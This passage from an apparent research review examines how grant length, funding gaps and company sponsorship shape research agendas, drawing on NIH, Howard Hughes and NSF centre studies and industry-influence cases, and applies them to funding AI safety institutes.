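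For publications, the link remained within groups, where a ten-point rise in the non-federal share went with a fall of about 0.8 points in the chance of publishing. But Funk and colleagues count a paper only if PubMed's records of government grant numbers link it to one of the group's grants. A group that moved from federal to company money could therefore publish just as much and still seem to publish less. Babina and colleagues matched papers to authors by name, so their estimate does not have this flaw.

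The make-up of the groups also changed. When a group's non-federal share rose by ten percentage points, its proportion of students and postdocs fell by about 0.6 points. Comparing different groups would have suggested the opposite, because students and postdocs made up 36% of groups that began with a sizeable non-federal share and 29% of fully federal groups. The fall within groups is small, but trainees take a group's methods into the rest of the field, so it could affect agendas long after the grant ends.

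### Time left on the grant

Babina and colleagues divided people in programmes that lost money into those whose grants were less than two years old at the time of the cut and those whose grants were older and closer to renewal. Federal funding fell by about 20% in the first group and 39% in the second, and the increase in patents came entirely from the second. People with newer grants could apparently wait for the programme to recover, while those who needed new money that year had to take whatever funding they could find. The difference in papers between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

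So the length of a grant can determine whether a change of funder affects the research at all. It could also affect which projects researchers choose during the grant. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding without strong results by the end of the grant. The method worked, and in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel prize in 2007. His case doesn't show how many other researchers dropped projects on reviewers' advice.

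### The Howard Hughes investigators

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two funders. The standard NIH grant, the R01, lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large non-profit, appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction, and keeps paying them for two years if it doesn't renew their appointment. Manso's model favours this kind of arrangement.

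The institute seems to do what it promises. It dropped 15.5% of investigators at the first review and 28% of those who reached the second. A scientist's recent achievements predicted renewal at the second review but not at the first. At these rates, about 61% of appointees would reach a third term, so the difference in length between this funding and an R01 is much larger than a comparison of single terms suggests.

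Azoulay and colleagues compared the 73 investigators the institute appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 scientists who had won one of five prestigious early-career prizes, because the institute does not appoint by lottery and they had no list of the candidates it narrowly rejected. The prize winners still needed NIH money to run their laboratories. The researchers learned from interviews with the institute's administrators what its juries looked for, such as highly cited papers written independently of a former supervisor. They used these criteria, along with NIH funding, career age, gender, degree and type of laboratory, to estimate each scientist's probability p of appointment.

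Each prize winner then counted in the comparison with a weight of

p / (1 − p).

A prize winner with an estimated 50% chance of appointment has a weight of 1. One with a 10% chance has a weight of 0.11, so nine such people together count about as much as one with a 50% chance. This weighting makes the comparison group resemble the investigators on everything in the list. Azoulay and colleagues left out four investigators whose records were too strong for any prize winner to match, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. They then subtracted each scientist's earlier output, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

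By this method, appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%. The number of their papers among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences rose by 55%, and the number in the top 1% rose by 97%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse in citations than any of their earlier work.

Azoulay and colleagues treat the failures as a sign that researchers took on riskier projects. The failures are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because people who publish 39% more papers will have more bad ones by chance. Failures rose about as fast as papers, so the failure rate per paper hardly changed, while the rate of top-1% papers rose by about 42%. Both calculations are rough because the estimate for failures comes from a simpler comparison than the others.

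Evidence on research topics bears more directly on agendas. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the subject keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. After appointment, investigators' keywords overlapped with their own earlier ones about 10% less than the prize winners' did. Their keywords were also newer to science, and a wider range of journals cited their papers. This is a moderate change of agenda.

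The programme's benefits also took years to appear. For three years after appointment, the two groups produced about the same, and the prize winners may have been slightly ahead in highly cited papers. The investigators moved ahead only after four or five years, so anyone evaluating the programme after two would have concluded that it had no effect.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of grant length, because Howard Hughes investigators also get more money, more freedom, better feedback and a prestigious name. Per dollar, they publish no more than NIH grantees. Azoulay and colleagues cite separate work suggesting that the prestige adds little, but the other features come as a package, and an institute that copied only the five-year term might benefit much less.

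### What professors say they would do

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used hypothetical grants to separate the effect of grant length from other factors. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities to imagine receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2m for between two and ten years, with both figures drawn at random. Each professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would make to their research. Because the draws were random, professors given long hypothetical grants were, on average, no different from those given short ones.

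Just over half chose riskier projects. A longer grant did not detectably raise that proportion overall, but doubling the grant's length moved tenured professors, who have permanent jobs, towards risk by about seven percentage points more than it moved the others.

The clearest effect of longer grants was that fewer professors would use them to work faster. Doubling the length cut that proportion by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. With larger grants, professors were more likely to expand projects they already had and somewhat less likely to try new directions, though the second result weakens once Myers and Tham allow for the number of effects they tested.

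All these effects are small for changes a funder might realistically make. Lengthening or enlarging a grant by 15–30% moved the choices by only one or two percentage points.

Myers and Tham also measured how much professors would pay for time. They offered each one a shorter grant of a stated size and asked how large a longer grant would have to be to seem equally good. The answers fit a formula in which the value of a grant with amount A and duration D is proportional to

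A^γ × D^(1 − γ), with γ ≈ 0.77.

Under this formula, a professor with $1m for three years would accept about $810,000 if the grant lasted six years instead. For a grant close to the average, an extra year was worth roughly $50,000, or about 7% of the grant.

Only 3.3% of the professors who received an invitation completed the survey, although Myers and Tham found that respondents resembled the others in grants and publications. Professors may also misjudge how they would behave. The hypothetical grant came on top of their existing guaranteed funding, which averaged about $430,000 over five years, so lengthening it might not change much for a professor whose laboratory would survive without it.

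### How selection could reconcile the two studies

The Howard Hughes comparison suggests that funding terms matter a great deal, but the survey suggests that a grant's length and amount matter little. Both could be right if long, open-ended funding mainly affects which researchers get it.

Suppose one researcher in five is an explorer, who picks a risky project 80% of the time under any grant. Everyone else does so 20% of the time. A funder whose grants go to a cross-section of researchers will pay for risky projects

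(0.2 × 80) + (0.8 × 20) = 32% of the time.

Suppose a second funder offers longer grants, and explorers make up half of its grantees. Its figure is (0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × 20) = 50%. If the longer grants also raise everyone's willingness to take risks by two points, the figure becomes 52%. A comparison of the two funders would show a gap of 20 points, but the longer grants would have caused only two of them.

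Myers and Tham lean towards this view and conclude that grant design affects who seeks the money more than what they do with it. But scientists cannot apply to become Howard Hughes investigators. Universities nominate them and have only a few places each, so explorers have little chance to put themselves forward. The jury might still recognise people who are about to branch out. Azoulay and colleagues admit that they cannot exclude this, though the investigators and the prize winners had previously worked on equally novel topics. Selection is more plausible among junior staff, who choose their laboratories. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90.

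The studies may also conflict less than they seem. The typical investigator was about to get tenure when the institute appointed them, and tenured professors were the ones in the survey who responded to grant length. The institute also changed several terms at once, and by much more than 30%.

Long grants may make researchers more exploratory, or they may select those who already are. The difference may not matter to a single funder, but it matters a good deal to the field. If the exploratory researchers would have found other money and done the same work, a long grant moves them from one institute to another without changing the field's agenda. It changes the agenda only if they would otherwise have had to leave the field or take up less risky research.

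### When the money arrives late

Fixed terms can also affect research through gaps between grants. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories whose R01 grants the NIH renewed, sometimes with a delay in funding. All the laboratories won renewal, so those with a gap were not simply the ones that had failed to win more funding. They linked university payrolls to tax and census records and compared people in interrupted laboratories with those in laboratories with continuous funding.

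In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member was later not working in the United States by 40%, from roughly 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of these people seem to have left the country permanently. Those who stayed and worked earned 20% less than peers whose funding was not interrupted. Students and postdocs were affected most, while professors were unaffected. Gaps had no effect in laboratories with several R01s, presumably because another grant could cover the wages.

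Tham and colleagues do not measure whether the surviving laboratories changed research topics. But a project often depends on one or two junior people who know how to run it, and if they leave during a funding gap, the renewed grant may pay for different research.

This finding suggests that the survey may understate the value of longer grants. Professors would give up only about 7% of a grant for an extra year, but funding gaps don't harm them. Myers and Tham did not ask students or postdocs, who might have been willing to give up much more.

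### The American cuts of 2025

A much larger disruption has since occurred at the NIH. *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that the agency issued 12,588 grants in 2025, compared with an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade. It awarded 1,319 fewer R01s, a drop of 24%, and supported fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016. AAU, the association of leading American research universities, reported that a coalition urged Congress in 2026 to keep researchers from moving abroad. Both organisations advocate more research funding. Their figures show that funding fell, but they don't measure how researchers responded.

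The effects of the 2025 funding cuts will be harder to measure than those of the older cuts. Babina and colleagues could compare a field that lost funding with fields that kept it, but the 2025 cuts reached almost every area of biology and medicine, leaving few unaffected researchers for comparison.

The effects could also be larger than the earlier estimates imply. When a few narrow programmes lost money, their researchers could turn to private funders that faced no other sudden demands, but thousands of laboratories cannot all do this at once. The people in Tham and colleagues' study also lost their funding only temporarily, whereas many laboratories in 2025 will have had no renewal to wait for.

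### Researchers without tenure but with other offers

AI safety institutes differ from American university laboratories in that few of their staff outside the university centres have anything like tenure, and many could move to an AI company for several times their pay.

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety institutes should be the harm from funding gaps, because it requires only that people's wages depend on a single grant. An institute with one dominant donor is like a laboratory with one R01, except that its leaders' wages are also at risk. The staff would probably fare differently, since a biologist caught in a gap may end up out of work or on lower pay, while an AI researcher may have a better-paid company job within weeks. Counting the unemployed would therefore miss nearly all of the researchers an institute loses. Those researchers might continue to work on safety, but the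 company would choose the questions.

Staff who have already turned down such offers might sit out a short gap, but not if the institute can no longer employ them.

The survey's result on tenure is harder to apply to safety researchers. A professor without tenure faces a promotion decision on a date set by the university, and a longer grant does not postpone it. At an independent institute, the grant pays the salaries, so a longer grant can itself provide job security if the institute offers longer employment contracts. Longer grants might therefore make safety researchers bolder, even though they did not have this effect on professors without tenure.

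Job offers from companies could encourage or discourage long, risky projects. A researcher who can easily find another job has less to fear from a failed project, which should encourage risk. But the same offers increase the salary a researcher gives up for each year spent waiting for a result. None of these studies includes researchers with such offers, so a funder would have to find out by trying.

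The findings on funding sources apply in part to safety institutes. An institute that replaced government funding with company money would probably shift modestly away from basic research, by around six points. Donor money might cause no shift, or a shift toward basic research. The rise in patents probably has little direct equivalent, since alignment methods are hard to sell. But an institute that needs a company's models or computing power may have to sign a contract that limits what it can publish, much as the university laboratories did.

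The Howard Hughes investigators' results were unremarkable for four or five years, which should worry anyone who plans to judge a safety institute quickly. The current awards to Redwood Research and Epoch AI will both end sooner than that. Alignment research may well show results sooner than biology, since an experiment on a model can take hours and one on mice can take months, but theoretical work has no such advantage. If a funder gave some theorists two years and others six, and compared them when the shorter grants ended, it could easily find no difference, or find that the theorists with short grants were ahead.

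## Evaluations of fixed-term centres funded by government and industry

Since 1985 the US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded large university centres, called Engineering Research Centers, for ten or eleven years each. By comparison, six years would be a long grant for an AI safety institute. Companies also helped to fund the centres, most of which continued operating after their NSF funding ended. Their later history is evidence of what happens to a research agenda when government funding ends and company funding continues.

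NSF also runs an older programme, the Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers. Its centres receive a small public grant and get just over half their money from membership fees, mostly paid by companies.

### A decade of public money

Each Engineering Research Center takes on a technology too broad for one university department, such as computer-assisted surgery or power electronics. It has to do basic research, build working test systems, teach students and collaborate with companies. A new centre now gets $3.5m a year from NSF, rising to at most $6m, according to the ERC Association's fact sheet *Engineering Research Centers*. Companies pay a fairly small share. In 2009 they supplied 11% of the centres' support, while NSF supplied 41%, other federal agencies 28% and universities 12%, according to *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*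 (Williams and Lewis, 2010).

The ERC Association's *NSF Program Management*, a history of how NSF ran the programme, traces the end date to a request from the White House budget office in 1986. NSF set the term at eleven years and later cut it to ten for centres founded from 1998 on. Reviewers visit every year, and NSF can drop a centre after its third-year or sixth-year review, as it did with eight of the 64 centres it had supported by 2014. In each of the last two years, NSF pays about two-thirds of the previous year's amount, so a centre receiving $4m would get roughly $2.7m and then $1.8m before NSF funding ends. This gradual reduction gives students, who are among those hurt most by funding gaps, time to finish their dissertations.

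NSF attached firm conditions to this money. One centre founded in 1987 appeared to have ignored the goals in its own proposal, so NSF paid only half of the next year's grant until the centre changed its research plan. A centre's "original agenda" was therefore partly NSF's, and researchers who later moved away from it were not always giving up work they had wanted to do.

Centres could compete for a second term. Of the 13 eligible centres from the first four cohorts, ten competed and three won. Only one of those, a biotechnology centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), completed a second full term. NSF staff preferred to fund new fields over ones they had already supported for a decade. A centre that wanted to continue its existing work had to find another funder, and many early centres started looking late because their directors had expected to win a second term.

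### Membership fees and votes

NSF developed its cooperative centre model by trying three approaches in the 1970s: an advice service for furniture makers, a broker between companies and universities, and a polymer centre at MIT that companies paid to join. *Research Center Sustainability and Survival* (Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues, 2012) reports that only the MIT centre attracted lasting support from industry. NSF used it as the model for later cooperative centres.

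A typical centre today has 17 members, which pay an average of $47,000 a year, according to Sundstrom, McGowen and Gray in *U.S. NSF IUCRC Program Redesigned*. Seventeen full fees would total about $800,000, but the average centre collects $645,000, presumably because some members pay less. NSF contributes to administration, and centres must spend at least 90% of the fees on the direct costs of shared research, according to NSF's *Mission and History*.

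Professors propose projects, and companies vote on how relevant each one is to industry, which gives the companies a large say in which proposals are kept. Each member has one vote on an advisory board, whatever the member's size, and all members share the results equally. Board members also help set priority areas and evaluate the work, according to CMUSIC's *Industry*, a page from a centre at North Carolina State University.

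The voting rule can matter as much as the money. Suppose a centre can afford seven projects, and its professors propose ten. One is a theory project that all 17 members find fairly useful, but that none of them ranks among its top three. If each member votes for three favourites, the theory project gets no votes and drops out. If each member instead scores every project out of ten, the theory project might average 6. A project that three members love and 14 do not need would average

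(3 × 10 + 14 × 2) / 17 = 3.4.

The theory project now wins easily, with the same members and the same fees.

Companies can also leave. An average centre loses about 7% of its fee income when one company leaves and more than a fifth when three do, so a director can risk disappointing one member but not a group of them. Changes to the programme between 2016 and 2018 probably made directors more sensitive to the risk of losing members. Sundstrom and colleagues describe how the director's job shifted from technical leadership towards recruiting members. Directors who spend their time recruiting will hear a lot about what research companies want, and have good reason to propose it.

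Because members share results equally, a company has little reason to pay for product development that its rivals will also receive, and it may prefer to spend its fees on general questions. NSF calls the research fundamental and "pre-competitive", meaning it comes before the stage at which companies compete over products. However, the ERC Association's *Major Impacts on Academic Engineering*, a history of the Engineering Research Centers, calls the cooperative centres' work problem-solving and generally applied. Both descriptions come from people with a programme to promote, and neither includes a count of projects.

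A typical cooperative centre has 17 members, but a membership centre for AI safety would struggle to find that many companies that build the most advanced models. If it had five members, each would provide a fifth of the fees, and losing one would reduce fee income about as much as losing three does in a typical centre. The members would also vote on which weaknesses in their own products the researchers should look for, a conflict of interest that steelmakers rarely have when they pay for research on steel.

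### What companies gain

*Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers* (Adams, Chiang and Starkey, 2000) examines the programme through the company laboratories that took part. Laboratories that belonged to a centre were much more likely to value professors as consultants, write papers with them and hire their students. Membership was far more weakly associated with patents and research spending, which were each about 2% higher, and these differences were not always statistically significant. The estimates were larger for centres with NSF support, but those centres also tended to attract larger laboratories. Adams and colleagues tried to allow for laboratories choosing whether to join, but concluded that they had not fully separated the effect of a centre from the way companies and centres find each other.

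If companies join mainly to meet and hire people, they may tolerate basic research as long as it trains the right students. Member companies hire about 30% of the students who do research at the centres, according to NSF. AI companies compete hard for safety researchers, so recruitment is one of the better reasons to think that company fees could support basic alignment research. But an institute that satisfied its sponsors this way would keep losing its trained staff to them.

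### What happened when the term ended

By January 2010, 33 Engineering Research Centers had reached the end of their NSF support, and 27 of them were still operating. Williams and Lewis sent questionnaires to the directors of all 33. Twenty-six answered a short one and 14 answered a longer one.

More than 80% of the centres had less money than before, as did more than 70% of those that survived. The median surviving centre ran on about $2m a year, but a few that had grown very large raised the mean to about $6m. About 62% of the responding centres had fewer professors, and 57% had fewer graduate students. Most reported more short-term, applied projects as they came to rely more on companies. The ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies* adds that such projects may not suit a doctoral dissertation, so the shift could affect what the next generation of researchers learns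 to do.

Directors generally thought that basic research, shared equipment and staff, undergraduate research, and outreach were most at risk when NSF funding ended. NSF's money was the most flexible they had, so they had spent it on work that nobody else would pay for, and its loss mainly affected that work. This included long and risky basic research, which companies said they valued but most were unwilling to fund.

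A company's fee also bought less without NSF funding. Based on 2009 averages, each dollar from a company came with about $8 from other sources, which would have fallen to about $4.30 without NSF. To replace NSF's share, companies would have had to pay nearly five times as much for a programme that had just lost some of its prestige. Some company representatives struggled to justify even the existing fee to their employers, who asked why NSF was abandoning the research if it was so good.

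A safety institute that pays its theorists from a government grant runs the same risk, but the risk would be visible only in accounts that show how each piece of work is funded.

### How far to trust the directors

Williams and Lewis report that only a few centres had cut back on basic research and the development of enabling technology. This does not fit the other results, because it is hard to see how centres with less money and more applied work could have avoided such cuts. Suppose a centre spends $2m each on basic research, applied research and everything else. If its income falls to $4m and its applied research grows to $2.5m, only $1.5m remains, so basic research must shrink even if the centre stops all its teaching, outreach and administration.

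This may be partly because Williams and Lewis grouped basic research with technology development, so a director who had replaced some basic research with technology development could truthfully report no cut. Directors may also have judged their own centres more favourably than centres in general. The survey is therefore decent evidence that applied work grew, but weaker evidence that basic research shrank.

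Williams and Lewis found that 23 of the 27 surviving centres kept the main characteristics of an Engineering Research Center, which were cross-disciplinary work on whole systems, student involvement, and a combination of research, teaching and contact with industry. A centre could have kept these characteristics even if it had stopped all its basic research.

The directors wanted their centres to look successful, but many also wanted NSF to keep paying something, which gave them a reason to stress the damage. NSF commissioned the survey, and Williams had been executive director of one of the centres it covered. The ERC Association explains that this was deliberate, because directors would probably speak more freely to a former colleague than to an NSF official. They may well have done so, but this did not make the survey more independent.

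The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. These centres planned from the start to turn basic findings into working systems, so their research might have become more applied after ten years whoever funded it. More than 70% reported more patents, licences and other transfers of technology to companies, and Williams and Lewis suggest that some of these came from basic research begun under NSF. About 72% of the surviving centres also reported changes in their field or industry. Centres that kept their public funding would be the natural comparison, but only MIT's biotechnology centre did so for a second full term.

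Earlier studies found the same move towards applied work. The research institute SRI reported it in 1997 and 2000, but most of the centres in the first study were still receiving NSF funding, so their leaders were partly describing what they expected. In 2005 an NSF official surveyed 16 former centres and received eight completed replies. Most of the research was moving towards what industry wanted, but all the centres still did some basic research, and one had become more basic. The agreement between these studies is limited evidence because they all relied on the leaders of many of the same centres. A count of projects or papers before and after NSF funding ended would be much stronger evidence.

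The survey is also old, and more recent figures update only its survival rate, not its findings on research. According to the ERC Association, 39 of the 47 centres that had completed their terms (83%) still existed in 2019. It now lists 43 survivors, but two of them lost their NSF funding only in 2025, too recently to show whether they can last without it.

These rates leave out the centres that NSF dropped early. NSF has created 83 centres since 1985 and still funds 17, so 66 no longer have its support. The 43 listed survivors are 65% of those 66. An AI safety funder estimating how many new institutes will last should use this lower figure, because the funder can't tell in advance which ones will complete their terms.

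### Former cooperative centres

The best follow-up of the cooperative centres comes from the NCSU IUCRC Evaluation Team (2013), a group at North Carolina State University that NSF funds to evaluate the programme. The team traced 83 former centres and found that 79.5% were operating one year after NSF's money ended, but 59.1% were operating by 2012. An evaluation after one year would have missed about half of the closures.

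Centres that had outlived their NSF funding averaged about 80 publications, compared with 22 at centres NSF was still funding, and 41 graduate degrees, compared with 9. The weaker centres had closed and so were missing from the survivors' averages, and a few huge centres probably raised those averages, since the spread between centres was more than twice the average for both measures. The differences therefore don't show that losing public money made centres more productive. Numbers of professors and graduate students, which very large centres distorted less, were about the same in both groups.

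A centre's survival does not show whether it kept the same research questions. Gray and colleagues report that many surviving centres still looked much as they had under NSF, while others had changed their research focus or moved entirely to contract research, in which one company pays for a project of its own. Moving to contracts affects the research agenda because companies no longer share results, which had given them a reason to support work on general questions.

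Four successful centres that Gray and colleagues studied took different routes. A steel centre at the Colorado School of Mines kept the membership model through upheaval in the steel industry. A polymer centre at the University of Massachusetts, which was losing members, let companies choose which groups of projects to join. Villanova University's communications centre switched largely to contracts. Ohio State's welding centre became an independent institute that does about $25m of research a year. It now pays to belong to three cooperative centres at its old university, partly for access to well-trained students.

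The Massachusetts solution would appeal to a safety institute whose sponsors disagree. But once companies can pay for testing without paying for theory, the institute has to find separate sponsors for the theory project that everyone found fairly useful.

### Growth and closure

Losing public money did not always mean a smaller or narrower programme. Mississippi State's centre, which simulated the flow of air and other fluids, had a budget of about $17m when its NSF term ended in 2001. By 2010 its successor had nearly $50m and twice as many people, and had expanded into materials, physics, biology and satellite sensing. It grew by becoming a federation of separate centres, and much of the new money came from other federal agencies rather than companies. According to Williams and Lewis, the centre's leaders realised they could no longer keep NSF's balance of research, teaching and outreach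 because each sponsor was paying for specific research.

Researchers at North Carolina State's centre for processing electronic materials adapted their agenda to the needs of its main industrial sponsors, consortia of chipmakers, which supported the centre for several years after NSF stopped funding it. When silicon devices began to approach their physical limits, the chipmakers lost interest in funding large university centres for silicon research. The researchers sought money for work on molecular devices but could not raise enough for another centre, and they disbanded.

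A safety institute could be in a similar position if the design of AI systems changed. Company sponsors might then reasonably stop paying for tests of the old designs. Theorists who could show why a method should also work on the new designs would be useful, provided someone had kept funding them in the meantime.

### Who counts as a user

Other countries also combine public money with outside partners, but choose the partners differently. *Public-private partnerships in Research and Innovation* (Koschatzky, Kroll and colleagues, 2015) studied programmes in Australia, Austria, Sweden and the United States to find lessons for a new German programme.

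Australia's Cooperative Research Centres, which began work in 1991, must include "end-users", the public bodies or companies that will put the research to use. In the seafood centre, 14 of the 23 essential participants were private. The centre for bushfires and natural hazards had 43 participants, mostly fire services, other public agencies and universities. A safety institute built on the bushfire model might bring in hospitals, regulators or power companies, which are affected by AI systems they did not make. These partners might still prefer quick, practical answers to theory, but they would have less reason than AI companies to avoid awkward findings.

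The Australian government's own aims also changed. Its 1990 guidelines emphasised bringing outstanding researchers together and strengthening research training, along with economic and social benefits. By 2013 the main objective was to deliver those benefits through partnerships driven by end-users. A centre that followed the guidelines would have moved towards users even if no company had asked it to.

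Germany's Research Campus programme, which began in 2011, can give each of its nine centres €1m to €2m a year for up to 15 years, and companies and other partners must contribute at least as much again. The government hoped that small and medium-sized companies would take part, but large multinationals have been the main drivers. A matching rule may therefore not bring in a wide range of sponsors, because large companies can most easily afford to match a grant. In AI, these are often also the companies whose systems most need testing.

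These arrangements affect who has a say in the research, but they do not determine what the partners choose. A 15-year term could protect basic research if researchers control the projects. If they don't, it could subsidise companies' product development for 15 years.

### Surviving and keeping the agenda

Whether a centre survives does not show whether it kept its original research questions. The NCSU IUCRC Evaluation Team found that former cooperative centres were more likely to stay open if they had more members, had received NSF money for longer, had changed directors less often, and had lost their grants when American companies were increasing their research spending. The estimates are very imprecise. Each extra year of NSF money was associated with about four times the odds of survival, but the plausible range ran from 1.5 to 13. NSF may also have found ways to support the strongest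 centres for longer, in which case the extra years of funding were partly a result of their strength rather than a cause of it.

Gray and colleagues detected no benefit or harm from keeping the original model. Among the Engineering Research Centers, keeping it seemed to help. Eight of the ten most successful centres had planned to continue much as before, compared with three of the eight that struggled most. But Williams and Lewis identified the successful centres afterwards, and a centre with plenty of money can more easily afford to keep its model.

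Williams and Lewis list active industrial support among the factors that helped centres survive. However, SRI's 2000 study suggested that strong industrial support could make it harder for a centre to keep its original character, because companies paid for short projects and not for basic research, shared facilities or teaching. A funder that judges an institute by whether it has attracted company money may therefore reward it for losing the character the funder had hoped to preserve.

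Centres had a better chance of keeping their character if their field was still producing new problems, their university valued the work, and their professors felt ownership of the centre. SRI also found that research teams that shared a building broke up less. These findings are judgements from interviews, and nobody has tested them on a large number of centres. All of these conditions give people a reason to work together other than the next company project.

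Flexible money from another source can have the same effect. The University of Maryland's centre for systems research obtained $600,000 a year from the state legislature around the time of its sixth-year NSF review. The ERC Association describes this funding as the basis for the centre's long-term survival. By 2005 the centre's total support had reached $25m. Even so, it has often taken deeper cuts than the university's departments, and its staff has shrunk.

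The University of Colorado's centre for optical computing also had flexible money, but the university could take it away. Under an agreement with NSF, the centre kept the royalties from its inventions and spent them on student fellowships, equipment and new projects. The royalties came to about $30,000 a year for several years, and nobody objected. When they passed $1m in 2005, the dean of engineering cancelled the agreement and took the money for the college, and the centre eventually closed.

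The ERC Association advises directors to ask for permanent support between the fourth and sixth years of a ten-year term, while sponsors are still excited, and to get any agreement in writing. Proportionally, a safety institute with a three-year grant would have to ask during its second year, when its theorists may have no results.

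## Studies comparing what sponsored and unsponsored researchers work on

The directors of former engineering centres said their research had become more applied, but nobody counted the projects to check. In other fields, researchers have sorted papers by topic and sponsor to see whether companies pay for different topics than other funders do.

Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed this work across all fields and found 36 articles, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and found that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell. Seven analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and the other ten asked researchers about their experience.

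In the surveys and interviews, researchers with company funding tended to move towards applied work. Those who took company money also tended to be more supportive of companies helping to set research agendas. These answers are weaker evidence than a count of the topics researchers work on because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out, researchers may not notice outside influences on their choices.

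### Nutrients in obesity research

*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues) compared the topics of 213 randomised trials of nutrition treatments for obesity. It distinguished trials that changed people's intake of a nutrient from trials that changed whole foods or diets. The distinction matters because a food company can add a nutrient to a manufactured product and advertise the product as healthy, but cannot easily profit from advice to eat fewer manufactured products. Two-thirds of the trials with food-company funding changed nutrient intake.

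The topics did not differ significantly between funders, although the pattern looks like steering. Fabbri, Chartres and Bero also found no significant difference when they did the same comparison for 121 cohort studies, which follow people over time. Of the cohort studies funded by food companies, 37.5% dealt with nutrients and 31.3% with foods or food groups. Those percentages match 6 and 5 studies out of 16, so the company-funded group may have been too small to reveal anything but a very large difference. Many authors also did not disclose food-company money, and their papers would have been counted as unsponsored, making the two groups look more alike.

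Fabbri and colleagues used information from the companies themselves, but only two sponsors, Coca-Cola and the Mars Center for Cocoa Health Science, gave enough detail. About 40% of the projects they sponsored dealt with physical activity and 10% with highly processed foods, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The focus on physical activity fits Coca-Cola's interest in blaming obesity on inactivity. But the study covered only sponsored projects, so it cannot show how often other funders would have paid for research on physical activity.

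### A sugar trade group and a public institute

Internal documents can show how a research agenda came about. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) draws on 319 documents from the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had advised the American sugar industry's research foundation. The documents cover the foundation's dealings with the National Institute of Dental Research, a government institute that in 1966 began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade.

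The foundation knew by 1950 that sugar damaged teeth. Its annual report that year gave its aim as controlling decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". The foundation later helped pay for research on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up dental plaque. One line of research at the institute threatened the sales of the foundation's members because it would have ranked foods by the damage they do to teeth, and sugary foods were likely to rank worst.

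In September 1969 a senior scientist at the institute described its likely priorities at a foundation symposium. In October the foundation convened its own panel of experts, which included eight of the nine members of the committee choosing the institute's priorities. The only committee member not on the panel was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had identified table sugar as the worst contributor to one common type of cavity. Late that year the foundation sent the institute a report on promising research.

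Kearns and colleagues compared this report line by line with the institute's first call for research proposals, published in 1971. The institute had used 78% of the foundation's report. Text copied or closely paraphrased from the report filled 110 of the call's 274 lines on research priorities, or 40%. The call left out a standard test for ranking foods, although nobody had opposed one at the institute's workshop in March 1970. The institute did not begin to develop such a test until 1977. Basil Bibby, who sat on both committees, recalled that the institute had approved only one or two small grants on food and decay, which left no American group with enough money for significant work on the subject.

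A count of papers by sponsor would miss this episode, because the research that followed would appear as government-funded, and so in the unsponsored group. If companies influence public agendas as well as their own projects, the sponsored and unsponsored groups will look similar, and comparing them will understate the companies' influence. A count also cannot include a study that nobody carried out, whereas the documents show when the food test was under discussion and when it disappeared.

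The documents do not prove that the foundation caused the omission. The institute's scientist had already called cutting sugar consumption impractical as a public health measure at the September symposium, before the foundation wrote its report. The committee's October priorities also resembled those in the later report, so some of the shared text may record ideas the foundation first heard from the institute. Kearns and colleagues say it is unclear why the institute took this view. They had papers from only one trade association and could not interview the people involved.

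American court cases in the 1990s led to the publication of more than 70 million pages of tobacco company documents, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* says such documents made it possible to examine how the industry produced results to support its case. Few industries have left such records, and companies that courts force to open their files have probably behaved worse than most, so their documents are a poor guide to how often sponsors act this way.

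### Company ties in social media research

Social media research is closer to AI safety, because outside researchers in both fields need data or systems that companies control. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records to find whether each author had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for them, or collaborated with their staff. They counted a paper as having a tie if at least one author had one of these links within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

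By this measure, 49% of the papers had ties that their authors should have disclosed, but only 20% contained any sign of one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Sorting the papers by what their authors disclosed would have put about three-fifths of the tied papers in the independent group. This makes the lack of a clear difference in the obesity studies less reassuring.

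The definition of a tie is broad. A paper with five authors counts as tied if one of them wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher two years earlier. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and the top 10% accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. But public records also miss a lot of company funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors, only 14% of the years of company funding appeared in the public sources they had used for authors.

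Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers by topic by linking those that cite the same earlier works, because papers with many references in common probably concern similar things. An algorithm then divided this network into five groups of 31 to 82 papers. The researchers named each group for what its papers had in common: misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour.

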